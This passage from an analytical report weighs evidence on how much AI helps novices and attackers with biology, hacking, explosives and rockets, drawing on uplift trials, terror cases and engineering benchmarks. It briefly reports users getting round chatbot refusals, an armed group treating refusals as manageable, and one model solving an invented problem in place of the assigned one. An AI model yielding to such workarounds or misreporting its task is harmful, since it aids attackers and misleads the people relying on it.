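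A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a similar impression. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all the stages, compared with one of the five with only the internet. A gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had completed all the stages, and tests confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

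In early sessions, the Los Alamos researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The text version used in the trial seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed volunteers down.

### Why written and physical results differ

The difference between Zhang's results and Hong's may come from their very different tasks, since both studies used models of about the same age. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but in a laboratory the novice still has to hold the pipette, keep the sample clean and recognise unhealthy cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

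Participants' opinions support this. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show how to move one's hands. Participants with AI found it less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In the genetic engineering task, they often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often. An expert would have noticed many of these errors, which may be why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped these novices.

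Inexperience with AI could also be part of the explanation. Two in five of the people given AI access never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on one. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have been enough.

A modest benefit is also hard to detect in long physical tasks. Suppose that three successive tasks have success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%, so that 5.4% of people complete all three. If AI raised each rate by a tenth, to 66%, 33% and 33%, about 7.2% would complete them. A trial would need about 2,900 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, even though it means a third more people succeed. A written study that asks one question at a time can find an effect with far fewer people, because researchers can collect many answers from each person.

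### What a non-significant result can rule out

When a result is not statistically significant, the data do not clearly show an effect, but the true effect may still be large. In Hong's trial, the confidence interval for the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The results rule out a gain of that size. But because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

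The trial does not refute the view that AI lowers the barrier, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that the models of 2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. The participants also had free access to a laboratory with all the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to find. If AI is better at explaining than at helping people obtain what they need, supplying everything will make its effect on the whole project look larger than it is.

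### Hacking and the age of the models

Two studies by RAND, an American research institute, have shown that results go out of date quickly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people, some novices and some with technical experience, attempted three multi-step computer attacks in a safe test environment between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

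Most of the differences were not significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical group's by 5. The novices gained most on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going. Brobst and Klempner similarly predict that AI would help would-be attackers who would otherwise give up.

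Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and two in five of those needed three or more further messages to get round it. But in Zhang's study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign that safeguards were hard to overcome. A trial with the safeguards on measures what the public can get from a model today, while a trial with them off, like Hong's, comes closer to measuring what someone could get from an equally capable model stripped of its safeguards.

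Less than a month after the first study, RAND released a second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. With simple requests and minimal supervision, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the first study had failed at the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

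The second study had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift in the usual sense. But it showed that the first study's reassuring result no longer held for these challenges, because a person who could install the program did not need to understand the attack. Real systems may be harder to break into, since the challenges had no defenders to notice the attacker and respond.

Laboratory results may become outdated more slowly, because better software does not improve anyone's manual skills. Newer models should still make fewer of the errors that Hong's participants could not catch, and they may be better at judging a photograph of a failed experiment. Repeating Hong's trial with current models would show how much these improvements matter. But a laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, so the models in it will usually be old by the time the results come out.

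### How much carries over to explosives and rockets

No trial of whether AI helps novices with explosives seems to be public. The comparison by Gupta and colleagues would not list one, since it covers only CBRN weapons. Tests that ask chatbots about bombs, such as Tech Against Terrorism's, and the rocket design benchmark test the models, not novices using them.

The finding that AI helps people get started is the most likely to carry over. It appeared in both the laboratory and the hacking trial, and beginners in most technical subjects have similar trouble choosing sources and deciding what to do first. The written results probably also carry over, in the sense that a novice with a capable model that doesn't refuse could answer more questions about explosives than one with a search engine.

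The size of the advantage is harder to apply to explosives. Zhang's control group got only about 5% of its answers right, which left much room for improvement. Bomb instructions have been easy to find for decades, so a control group working on explosives might do much better, which would make the ratio smaller. The virology task in which everyone had the key paper also suggests a smaller advantage. However, nobody has measured how often beginners pick instructions that work.

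RAND's second study is weak evidence about bomb-making, because a failed command is much easier to recover from than a mistake with explosives. Hong's participants had to wait longer for their results, but they too could repeat a task as often as they liked. Errors that only slowed them down would be more harmful in bomb-making.

A simple bomb takes fewer steps than the work in Hong's trial, so AI help with one step is more likely to affect the final result. The trial's finding of no clear difference may therefore not apply to explosives. The most defensible estimate is that AI gives novices a modest benefit, larger in planning than in building, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger.

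Rocketry combines features of both fields. Designing a rocket resembles hacking because it happens on a computer, where a simulation can give quick feedback. Building and testing one is physical work, and a full-sized rocket costs far more than a dish of cells. A trial with novices would also test the wrong people, since novices are not the realistic builders of missiles.

### Why nobody can simply run the trial

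Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first in their advice on designing such studies. They say a task should not use hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should create any. A realistic trial on explosives would break both rules. More than 90% of Hong's participants failed to complete the core tasks, and an ethics board could hardly approve a trial in which that many beginners made mistakes with explosives. Making explosives without a licence is also a crime in many countries, and participants who succeeded would have learned how to build a bomb.

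Researchers could ask for written plans instead, as Amazon did for CBRN weapons. This would remove the physical danger, but graders would need a list of what a working device requires, and that list would itself be dangerous. For the same reason, Reflection AI deliberately left several key items out of the scoring guide for its virus trial, which makes the guide safer to keep but the scores less accurate. Some participants might also learn more than the researchers wanted.

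A government laboratory could run a more realistic trial in secret, with trained staff doing the dangerous work by following the novices' instructions. But outsiders could not check the results, and the trial would still not measure the novices' own manual skill.

A harmless substitute task is the most practical public option. Researchers could have beginners build and repair an unfamiliar radio kit, or carry out a chemistry procedure with safe ingredients, with and without AI. The trial could measure whether AI helps them choose between conflicting instructions, notice a mistake and recover from it. Amateur rocketry would also be suitable, since clubs already supervise beginners who build small rockets from commercial kits. A substitute that more closely resembled a weapon would reveal more about the real risk, but it would also teach participants more about building one.

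## What AI contributed to known plots and attacks

A report that an attacker used ChatGPT does not establish whether the person asked for help with the attack, whether the model gave a useful answer, whether the person acted on that answer, or whether the attempt would have gone the same way without it.

Investigators can usually tell from chat records whether someone asked a model for information and what it replied. To show that the person acted on the reply, they have to match it with what the person then bought, built or did. They can only estimate what would have happened without the model, based on the person's skills, accomplices and other sources of information. The answer may be a matter of degree, because an attack might still have happened, but later or with fewer deaths.

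In the cases known to the public, there is usually good evidence that somebody asked and little evidence that the answer made a difference.

### Four cases

| Case | Asked a chatbot? | Useful answer? | Acted on it? | Same outcome without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Yes | Some public information | Probably | Probably |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Yes, according to prosecutors | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
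| Delhi, November 2025 | Reportedly | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Britain, reported November 2026 | Apparently | Encouragement, a court heard | Unclear | Unclear |

On New Year's Day 2025, a US special forces soldier killed himself in Las Vegas in a vehicle that then exploded. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information, along with warnings. The company had an interest in saying so, but a soldier with his training could surely have found such information without a chatbot. A federal explosives official thought the device was less sophisticated than the soldier's military experience would suggest. If so, the chatbot did not make him an expert, though it may have filled gaps in his knowledge.

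In May 2025, a car bomb in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. US prosecutors alleged that he had asked an AI chat application about explosives a few days before another man came to stay with him. They accused the visitor of supplying a precursor and running experiments with the bomber over about two weeks. The visitor died in custody soon after his arrest, so no trial tested the allegations. If they are true, the bomber had materials, a partner and months to prepare, none of which came from the chatbot. His early questions may have influenced what the two men tried, but the partner seems to have mattered much more.

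The attack near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 killed more than ten people. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. Indian investigators described a network that included several doctors, and police had seized a large store of explosive material from it shortly before the attack. People with a scientific education and an organisation behind them had other ways to learn what they needed. They might also have made better use of a chatbot's answers than a novice, so the research could have saved them time or prevented mistakes.

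The British case is different. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) reports that a man described as a "doomsday prepper" made an explosive device, and that a court heard AI had encouraged him. The police raid on his flat led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Encouragement affects a person's intent, and someone who gets it from a chatbot can get the instructions elsewhere. The claim warrants some care, since a defendant may hope for a lighter sentence by partly blaming AI. Preparing for the collapse of society is also not the same as planning to attack anyone.

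In Britain, chatbots have a longer record of encouraging attackers than of giving them technical help. In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, the government's reviewer of terrorism laws, knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed a planned attack with the attacker. The man attempted an assassination in 2021 and later received a nine-year sentence. Hall said the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as Nair reported for the website LADbible.

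A July 2026 analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) examines whether ordinary chatbot conversations can form a grievance or an intention without an extremist directing them. Its examples include Las Vegas and Palm Springs. If this happened in either case, AI could have caused the attack without supplying technical information, and searching the chat records for bomb-making questions would not reveal it.

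### Counting the cases

Hall's remark was soon out of date. In December 2025, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a marked rise in such use over the year. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal, plotters used AI to learn and plan faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive, step-by-step guidance.

The count of at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 comes from an October 2026 analysis by ICCT, a research institute in The Hague. The analysis covers twelve plots, perhaps because one predates 2025. ICCT studied how attackers use chatbots to prepare violence, so it left out the much more common use of AI for propaganda. It then compared the plots with experts' predictions about malicious uses of AI.

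ICCT describes the twelve plots as "supported by AI chatbots" and regards AI as already facilitating terrorism. The word "supported" can cover very different amounts of help. ICCT opens its analysis with the August 2026 arrest of a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack. Police said the teenager might have used AI in the planning, but they withheld the details, so outsiders can't yet say what the AI did.

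An earlier GNET article gives two more examples. A 16-year-old who stabbed fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. A man arrested in New York the following month over an improvised explosive device said he had "used AI" to help make it. The Finnish boy could have written a manifesto and carried a knife without any help. AI may have provided real technical assistance in the New York case, but the public evidence for this is the suspect's own statement. GNET considers AI's specific impact hard to determine in both cases, as it is in Las Vegas.

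Every plot in ICCT's collection involved AI, so the collection cannot show whether such plots succeed more often than others without a similar group of non-AI plots for comparison. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, recorded 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, along with six deaths and 486 arrests. ICCT's eleven plots equal about a quarter of the 45 attacks, but they are spread over two continents and nearly two years, so the share of European attacks known to involve AI is presumably much smaller.

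Some attackers would use AI even if it made no difference to their attacks. If 30% of people of an attacker's age regularly asked chatbots for help with everyday tasks, and attackers were typical, 13 or 14 of the 45 would be chatbot users. Many of them would probably ask something about their plans. The number of cases involving AI may therefore rise only because attackers adopt popular technology along with everyone else.

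*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services saw the terrorist threat as persistent but not fundamentally changed. But most of those reports came out in 2025, too early to cover much of the rise that Broekaert and Webber described.

The largest public count is Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker lists publicly known incidents of terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence where someone used AI as an "operational assistant". That definition is wider than ICCT's because it has no geographical limit and includes mass violence without a political motive. When it announced the figures, Tech Against Terrorism did not say how much help AI must give to count as an assistant.

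The choice of cases affects how large AI's contribution appears. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) includes, alongside terrorist cases, the man suspected of starting a deadly fire in Los Angeles in 2025. He had asked ChatGPT for pictures of burning cities and about legal responsibility for an accidental fire, but neither request would have helped him start one.

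The figure of 70 deaths also needs care, because "linked to" means that people died in attacks where AI played some part. An attack that killed 15 people would add 15 to the total whether the model had corrected a serious error in the attacker's plan or only edited a manifesto.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram. According to HSToday, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, one of which belongs to the Islamic State, and some had been commanders. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich attributes this access to almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of trust-building.

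The factions' AI teams had five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. They managed paid accounts on several platforms, questioned the models and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up the chain of command. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one training session run by foreign jihadists.

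Interviewees described using AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another said the group once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

This is good evidence that the group asked for help and got some. Members of two warring factions gave similar accounts, and Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the accounts fit his own findings. The models sometimes refused, but the former members considered the refusals manageable.

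The evidence that AI made the group more dangerous is weaker. According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI had strengthened the group or argue that any of its attacks would have been impossible without AI. A passage of the report quoted by ASIS International makes a stronger claim, that several improvements reinforced each other and together "enabled complex operations" that would have been "impossible with any single enhancement alone". The two statements are compatible if the stronger one means that the improvements were more useful in combination, and leaves open whether the group could have made them without AI.

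Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, takes the study seriously but calls it "field testimony, not server logs". He points out in *The handler was the app* that nobody has proved these fighters became measurably more lethal.

In one story from the interviews, much of the work remained after the chatbot had answered. A commander wanted his men to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, and AI explained how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. By Ingram's account, mechanics also had to adapt the motorcycles, and the group went on to capture a base. As the sceptics would expect, the fighters took the idea from the film and learned the skill through practice. But an organisation willing to accept 18 deaths in training can turn rough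 advice into a working technique, which a lone attacker can't do.

The trainers make it even harder to isolate AI's contribution. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI reached Boko Haram the way tactics and skill with weapons and drones have long spread between armed groups. If a foreign specialist brings a laptop and years of combat experience, and the next attack goes better, the fighters may credit AI for an improvement that came from the specialist's experience. They may also have learned from their own losses. A group that has just lost 60 men out of 200 has a strong reason to try a smaller force, even without a chatbot's advice.

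Former fighters may also exaggerate to impress a researcher who has come to hear about AI, or because they would rather say that a machine improved a bomb than that they did. Others may play down what they knew for fear of prosecution, so the errors may not all run in the same direction. Each person gave about two interviews on average, so the 57 interviews are not 57 independent accounts. People who left the group, survived and agreed to talk may also differ from those who stayed.

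Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. Juelich, the best authority, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026, and the Washington Examiner gives the same years. Small Wars Journal may have confused the dates of the interviews with those of the events, because most of the AI use that interviewees described dates from 2024.

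The interviewees were therefore recalling what they had done a year or more earlier, with models much weaker than today's. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, but the improvements may not stop trained users. A model that is better at diagnosing faults would also be more useful to a group that got past the safeguards. The study could therefore overstate how easily Boko Haram would get help now and understate how useful that help would be.

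### Which cases come to light

Juelich describes systematic use of AI, whereas Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters mostly used it to make propaganda. The findings probably differ partly because Broekaert and Clarke searched public channels, where propaganda is meant to be seen. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes three years of examples of jihadists experimenting with AI, gathered by Steven Stalinsky and 14 colleagues at MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media. A large collection of experiments can establish interest, but not how many of them worked.

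What the public learns about AI's role in criminal cases depends on the available records. A commercial chatbot keeps a dated transcript in the user's own words, which is far easier to use in court than a library visit or a conversation with a friend. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly contain such transcripts. Other cases go uncounted because someone who runs an open-weight model at home may leave much less evidence, and because security agencies, as DW points out, often do not release what they know about the use of AI.

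News coverage probably inflates the count of plots involving AI, because reporters still treat a suspect's use of ChatGPT as news but wouldn't mention a search engine. When a suspect used both, the story is likely to focus on the chatbot.

Records can also distort comparisons between plotters who use AI and those who don't. Suppose 400 of 1,000 plotters use a chatbot, but it makes no difference, so 2% of each group succeeds. Police learn of all twenty successful attackers, eight who used AI and twelve who didn't. They also find 10% of the failed plotters who didn't use AI, about 59 people, but chat records help them find 20% of those who did, about 78.

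Among the cases known to police, 17% of plotters without AI succeeded (12 of 71), compared with 9% of those with AI (8 of 86). The chatbot would seem to roughly halve the chance of success, even though it had no effect. If plotters instead ran models on their own computers, and this hid many of their failures from the police, the same method would make AI look dangerous.

Successful and failed attacks leave different evidence too. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs attackers both died, so nobody could question them about what they had learned from a chatbot. A foiled plot can lead to a trial, where the full transcript comes out, but then nobody finds out whether the plan would have worked. Someone who gives up after a refusal, after following bad advice, or because a chatbot talked them out of it usually leaves no case. Lists of known cases therefore miss most of the occasions when AI was useless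 to an attacker or prevented an attack.

Courts have little reason to find out how useful a chatbot's answer was. A prosecutor can use a defendant's question about explosives to show intent even if the reply was wrong. OpenAI's statement about the Las Vegas attack dealt with whether the information was public, which matters to the company's reputation. No one in either setting needs to establish whether the attacker would have managed without the chatbot.

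### Judging what would have happened anyway

Judging cases one at a time can badly understate AI's contribution, because AI can cause a substantial share of attacks even when each would probably have happened without it. Suppose that AI raises a plotter's chance of success from 1% to 1.5% and never spoils an attempt that would have worked. Of every 15 successful attackers who used it, ten would have succeeded anyway and five would not. An investigator who could not tell them apart would correctly conclude that each attack would probably have happened without AI, even though AI had caused a third of them.

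So the three "Probably" entries in the table's last column are compatible with either a serious overall effect or none. The tracker's method has the opposite fault, because in this example it would list all 15 attacks as AI-assisted when only five depended on the assistance.

Experts who have studied the cases mostly expect something between these extremes. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that attacks were unlikely to succeed purely because of AI, and that nobody could say there would be many more attacks. He does expect many more attacks to involve AI in some way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Subrahmanian (2026) thinks AI will probably make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier while also giving the authorities better tools against terrorists, but he does not expect it to transform terrorism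 overnight.

It is also hard to know what the attacker would have used instead. For most technical questions, the alternative is a search engine or a manual, but sometimes it is a person. Dass thinks some lone attackers already turn to chatbots for the support that virtual planners used to give. Without the chatbot, they might go back to a human planner and attempt much the same attack at a greater risk of discovery, so the chatbot could have helped them avoid discovery even if it taught them nothing new.

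Adam Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information. He puts more weight on speed and ease, and on the difference between finding a manual and having a "coach". Coaching should be visible in a long conversation, where the user reports a problem, tries a suggestion and comes back. A single question answered from public sources is poor evidence of coaching. It is unclear from most published accounts which of these took place.

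Some records could help show whether a chatbot's advice mattered. If someone failed repeatedly, described the failure to a chatbot, changed one thing on its advice and then succeeded, the advice very likely mattered. A mistake that appears both in the chatbot's answer and in the finished device would show that the builder had followed the answer. Investigators could also check whether the person had found the same information elsewhere before asking. None of this would be conclusive, but it would be much better evidence than the mere fact that a suspect had a ChatGPT account.

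No single organisation holds all the necessary records. The AI company has the conversation, the police have the device and the suspect's other searches, an intelligence agency may know about accomplices, and a researcher such as Juelich may have spoken to people who were there. Rebecca Hersman has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearance and AI company representatives could combine such information without publishing it. She told the Washington Examiner that interviews like Juelich's are imperfect on their own but could be very valuable alongside other intelligence.

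## How much AI helps with rockets and spacecraft

The known plots and attacks linked to AI mostly involved bombs, guns or knives. Evidence about rockets comes mainly from engineering tests, in which a model designs something and a computer simulation checks the design. AI has become good at the part of rocketry done on a computer, but these tests leave out most of the work that makes a large rocket hard to build.

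### Training a model to design rockets

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) reports the clearest early experiment, which connected language models to RocketPy, a program that simulates the flights of large amateur rockets. A model picked a commercial motor from a list and chose the rocket's shape and materials. RocketPy then simulated the flight, and a formula scored the result out of 100.

The models had two tasks. The first, based on a student competition, was to reach a set altitude. Accuracy counted for half the score, and the rest depended on cost, a gentle landing, little sideways drift and the rocket staying in one piece. The second, harder task was to land by parachute as close as possible to a chosen point. Simonds gave the same tasks and tools to a person with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions, who had ten attempts at each.

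| Designer | Altitude, start | Altitude, best | Landing, start | Landing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced person | 44.3 | 76.6 | 46 | 91.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 75.7 | 28.5 | about 69 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 60.6 | about 69 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Small model with special training | 19 | 80.0 | 2 | 95.6 |

The starting score is the first attempt for the person, the average of ten separate designs for Claude and o1, and the average before training for the small model. On the altitude task, Claude and o1 began well ahead of the person, presumably because they had learned basic rocketry in their general training. But the person learned faster from the simulator's feedback and reached 76.6 on the fifth attempt, a score Claude had not matched after 30 attempts. On the landing task, the person beat both Claude and o1 by about 20 points.

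Simonds then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, separately on each task. The model proposed a group of designs, the simulator scored them, and the training made the model more likely to produce designs like the higher-scoring ones in each group. Nobody had to explain to the model why those designs were better. Its average score rose from 19 to 76 on the altitude task and from 2 to 94 on the landing task. Its best simulated landing was within 12 metres of the chosen point.

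Simonds estimates that the model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to overtake the person, who had only ten. The person might have done better with more practice, and a professional aerospace engineer might have beaten them both. On the landing task, however, the trained model's average design ended up better than the person's best, so its lead did not come only from keeping the luckiest of many designs. Each task had a single target, so the results do not show whether the model had learned to design rockets in general or only to solve those two problems.

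Simonds warned that such training "could significantly lower barriers to developing dangerous technologies", because rapid trial and error in a simulator could replace expertise that used to be scarce or secret. He also doubted that governments could control this by regulating only models that take a lot of computing power to train. His own result supports this doubt, since the model that beat the person was small and free to download. But anyone repeating the method needs a simulator that matches reality, a sensible scoring formula and the skill to run the training, and Simonds did not test whether a novice could manage that.

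### Newer models and engineering agents

Nobody seems to have published scores on Simonds's RocketBench for today's much stronger models, but tests of spacecraft planning give some idea of how much models have improved.

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, gave AI agents a problem from an international competition, which asks teams to plan routes for a fleet of asteroid-mining spacecraft. Experts wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for a good strategy. The average score rose from 9.3 to 17.2 over two years of models, ending with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. However, no attempt produced a valid route. The models mixed up physical units, got the start and end conditions of journeys wrong and wasted time on debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked the strategies, including its own, so it may have been too generous to itself.

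Agents from 2026 did better at turning a strategy into a workable plan. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 35 problems of seven kinds, such as scheduling satellite photographs and designing groups of satellites, with two hours for each problem. The agents running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced plans that obeyed all the physical constraints in all 35 problems.

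Wang and colleagues also compared the agents with the best results from specialist planning methods. The best agent scored higher on four of the seven kinds of problem and came within about three points on a fifth. It trailed by 13 and 27 points on the other two, which involved the most geometry. There were only five problems of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes invented a plausible problem and solved it instead of the one it was given, although unclear instructions may have caused some of the failures.

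Other engineering results are more mixed. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gave eight models 47 design tasks with feedback from industrial simulators, and the tasks were hard even for GPT-5.4, the most consistent model. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *AeroTherm-GPT* that general-purpose models fail at the many-stage work of engineering heat shields for very fast vehicles, and propose a specialised system that checks and repairs their output.

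Simonds' training method also works outside rocketry, but with smaller gains. In *SciDesignBench* (2026), a small model that learned from simulator feedback improved from 30% to 41% on one drug-design task and from 42% to 59% on another. The rocket tasks may have suited the method unusually well because a simulator can score a flight quickly and in fine detail.

Many researchers now leave the calculations to ordinary engineering software and use the language model to operate it. *PLUTO* (2026) turns a plain-language description of a mission into constraints for software that plans how one spacecraft approaches another. *RocketAgent* (2026) describes an agent that designs part of a liquid-fuel rocket engine. The model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes this way, but the user still has to know whether the software is solving the right problem.

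### Hobby rockets

*RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build real rockets. Simonds' paper had reported that models struggle to turn simulation results into better designs, so the Carnegie Mellon University team had Claude Code operate existing programs for simulating flights, drawing parts and estimating weights. The team then made the parts on 3D printers.

They flew four rockets on 3 May 2026. All four went up stably, and two came back fit to fly again. Another broke apart when its parachute system fired late, and the fourth hit the ground at high speed because its parachute never came out. Four stable launches are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. If only 70% of such rockets flew stably, a team would still get four in a row about a quarter of the time.

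Only two of the rockets carried instruments to measure altitude, and they reached about 80% and 84% of their simulated altitudes. RocketPy, which Simonds used, has predicted altitudes to within 2% in documented test flights. Pak and colleagues used a different simulator, and their printed rockets may have differed from the designs in ways that slowed them down.

The AI did only part of the work. Pak and colleagues drew some parts themselves, ran the printers by hand and repaired cracks in the finished bodies. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement. They say the system saved a lot of time, but they did not fly any rockets designed without it, so how much time it saved is unknown. The team also had rocketry experience, since it included members of a rocketry club and at least one person who already held a certificate to fly high-powered rockets.

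The club provided safeguards unrelated to AI. The team bought factory-made motors, and American hobbyists can buy the larger ones only with a certificate from a rocketry association, which they earn by successfully launching and recovering a rocket. A safety officer inspected all four rockets, and the team made the changes the officer suggested. For hobbyists, AI seems to save time on a project that clubs already teach people to do safely.

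### What simulation leaves out

Simonds' models and the Carnegie Mellon team both started with motors that others had designed, made and tested. The builder of a large rocket usually has to develop the engines or get them from another organisation. A simulator takes the engine's performance as an input and cannot make the propellant, find a flaw in a particular batch or protect the people who handle it.

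Searching for the highest simulated score can also make a design look better than it is. Suppose every design would really score 70, but the simulator can be off by up to 10 points either way. The best of ten designs would then appear to score about 78, and the best of 1,000 almost 80. A model that tries thousands of designs may therefore find some that score well only because of simulator errors, as well as some that are good, and only a real test can tell them apart.

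Bajema and Zarka make a similar point about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A promising simulation may fail in an experiment, and being able to design something doesn't mean being able to produce it reliably. They also note that few teams have expertise in both AI and weapons, and that bureaucracy can keep the two kinds of experts apart even in a well-funded state. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice.

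It is especially hard to make a machine with many parts reliable. If a rocket has 1,000 parts that all have to work, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the whole rocket works only about 37% of the time. For the rocket to work 90% of the time, each part could fail only about once in 9,500 uses. Engineers add backups for this reason, but backups add weight and can also fail.

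Showing that a rocket is reliable takes many flights. Without other evidence, its builders would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it works at least 90% of the time. A hobbyist could fly a small rocket that often, but 29 flights of a large one would be expensive, and other governments would notice. Engineers reduce the number of flights by testing engines and parts on the ground. AI can help them reject bad designs earlier and interpret the results of a failed test, but only if they have the test stands, instruments and staff to produce those results.

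In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) are less confident that these barriers will last. They think AI may soon replace some of the skilled staff a nuclear weapons programme needs and pass on tacit knowledge that used to take years to acquire. Companies have a commercial reason to make their models better at mathematics, coding and science, so this help would improve even if nobody set out to build a weapons model. Similar reasoning applies to rocket engineers, but less well to the technicians who weld tanks and run test stands, unless robots take over that work.

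### Short-range weapons

Armed groups have made short-range rockets for decades without AI. These rockets are smaller and cheaper than launch vehicles, and a group may accept poor accuracy and frequent failures. A weapon doesn't have to come back intact, so the parachute failures at Carnegie Mellon are not very reassuring about misuse. But AI would add least to the simplest weapons, which these groups already know how to make. It could add more to guidance, which is largely software work that a group can partly test in simulation.

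SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from its 2026 yearbook, finds that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. Anthropic's simulated drone tests are therefore probably a better guide to the danger from these drones than RocketBench, which involved no guidance software.

Cheap manufacturing may matter more than AI for small weapons. In March 2026, an independent engineer publicised an inexpensive prototype of a guided rocket. Ynetnews' *This dirt-cheap 3D-printed missile is raising red flags for security agencies worldwide* mentions AI in general terms but describes no use of it in the project, and gives no test results. On that evidence, the prototype shows that cheap electronics and 3D printing are making such weapons easier to build, whether or not its maker also used a chatbot.

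Hobby skills can also be put to military use quickly. Allison and Herzog point out that Ukraine's drone-racing community became the core of the country's military drone operations. The hobbyists already knew how to build and fly drones, and during the war they gained money, a purpose and constant practice. An AI model could not provide such a community, though it might help one learn faster.

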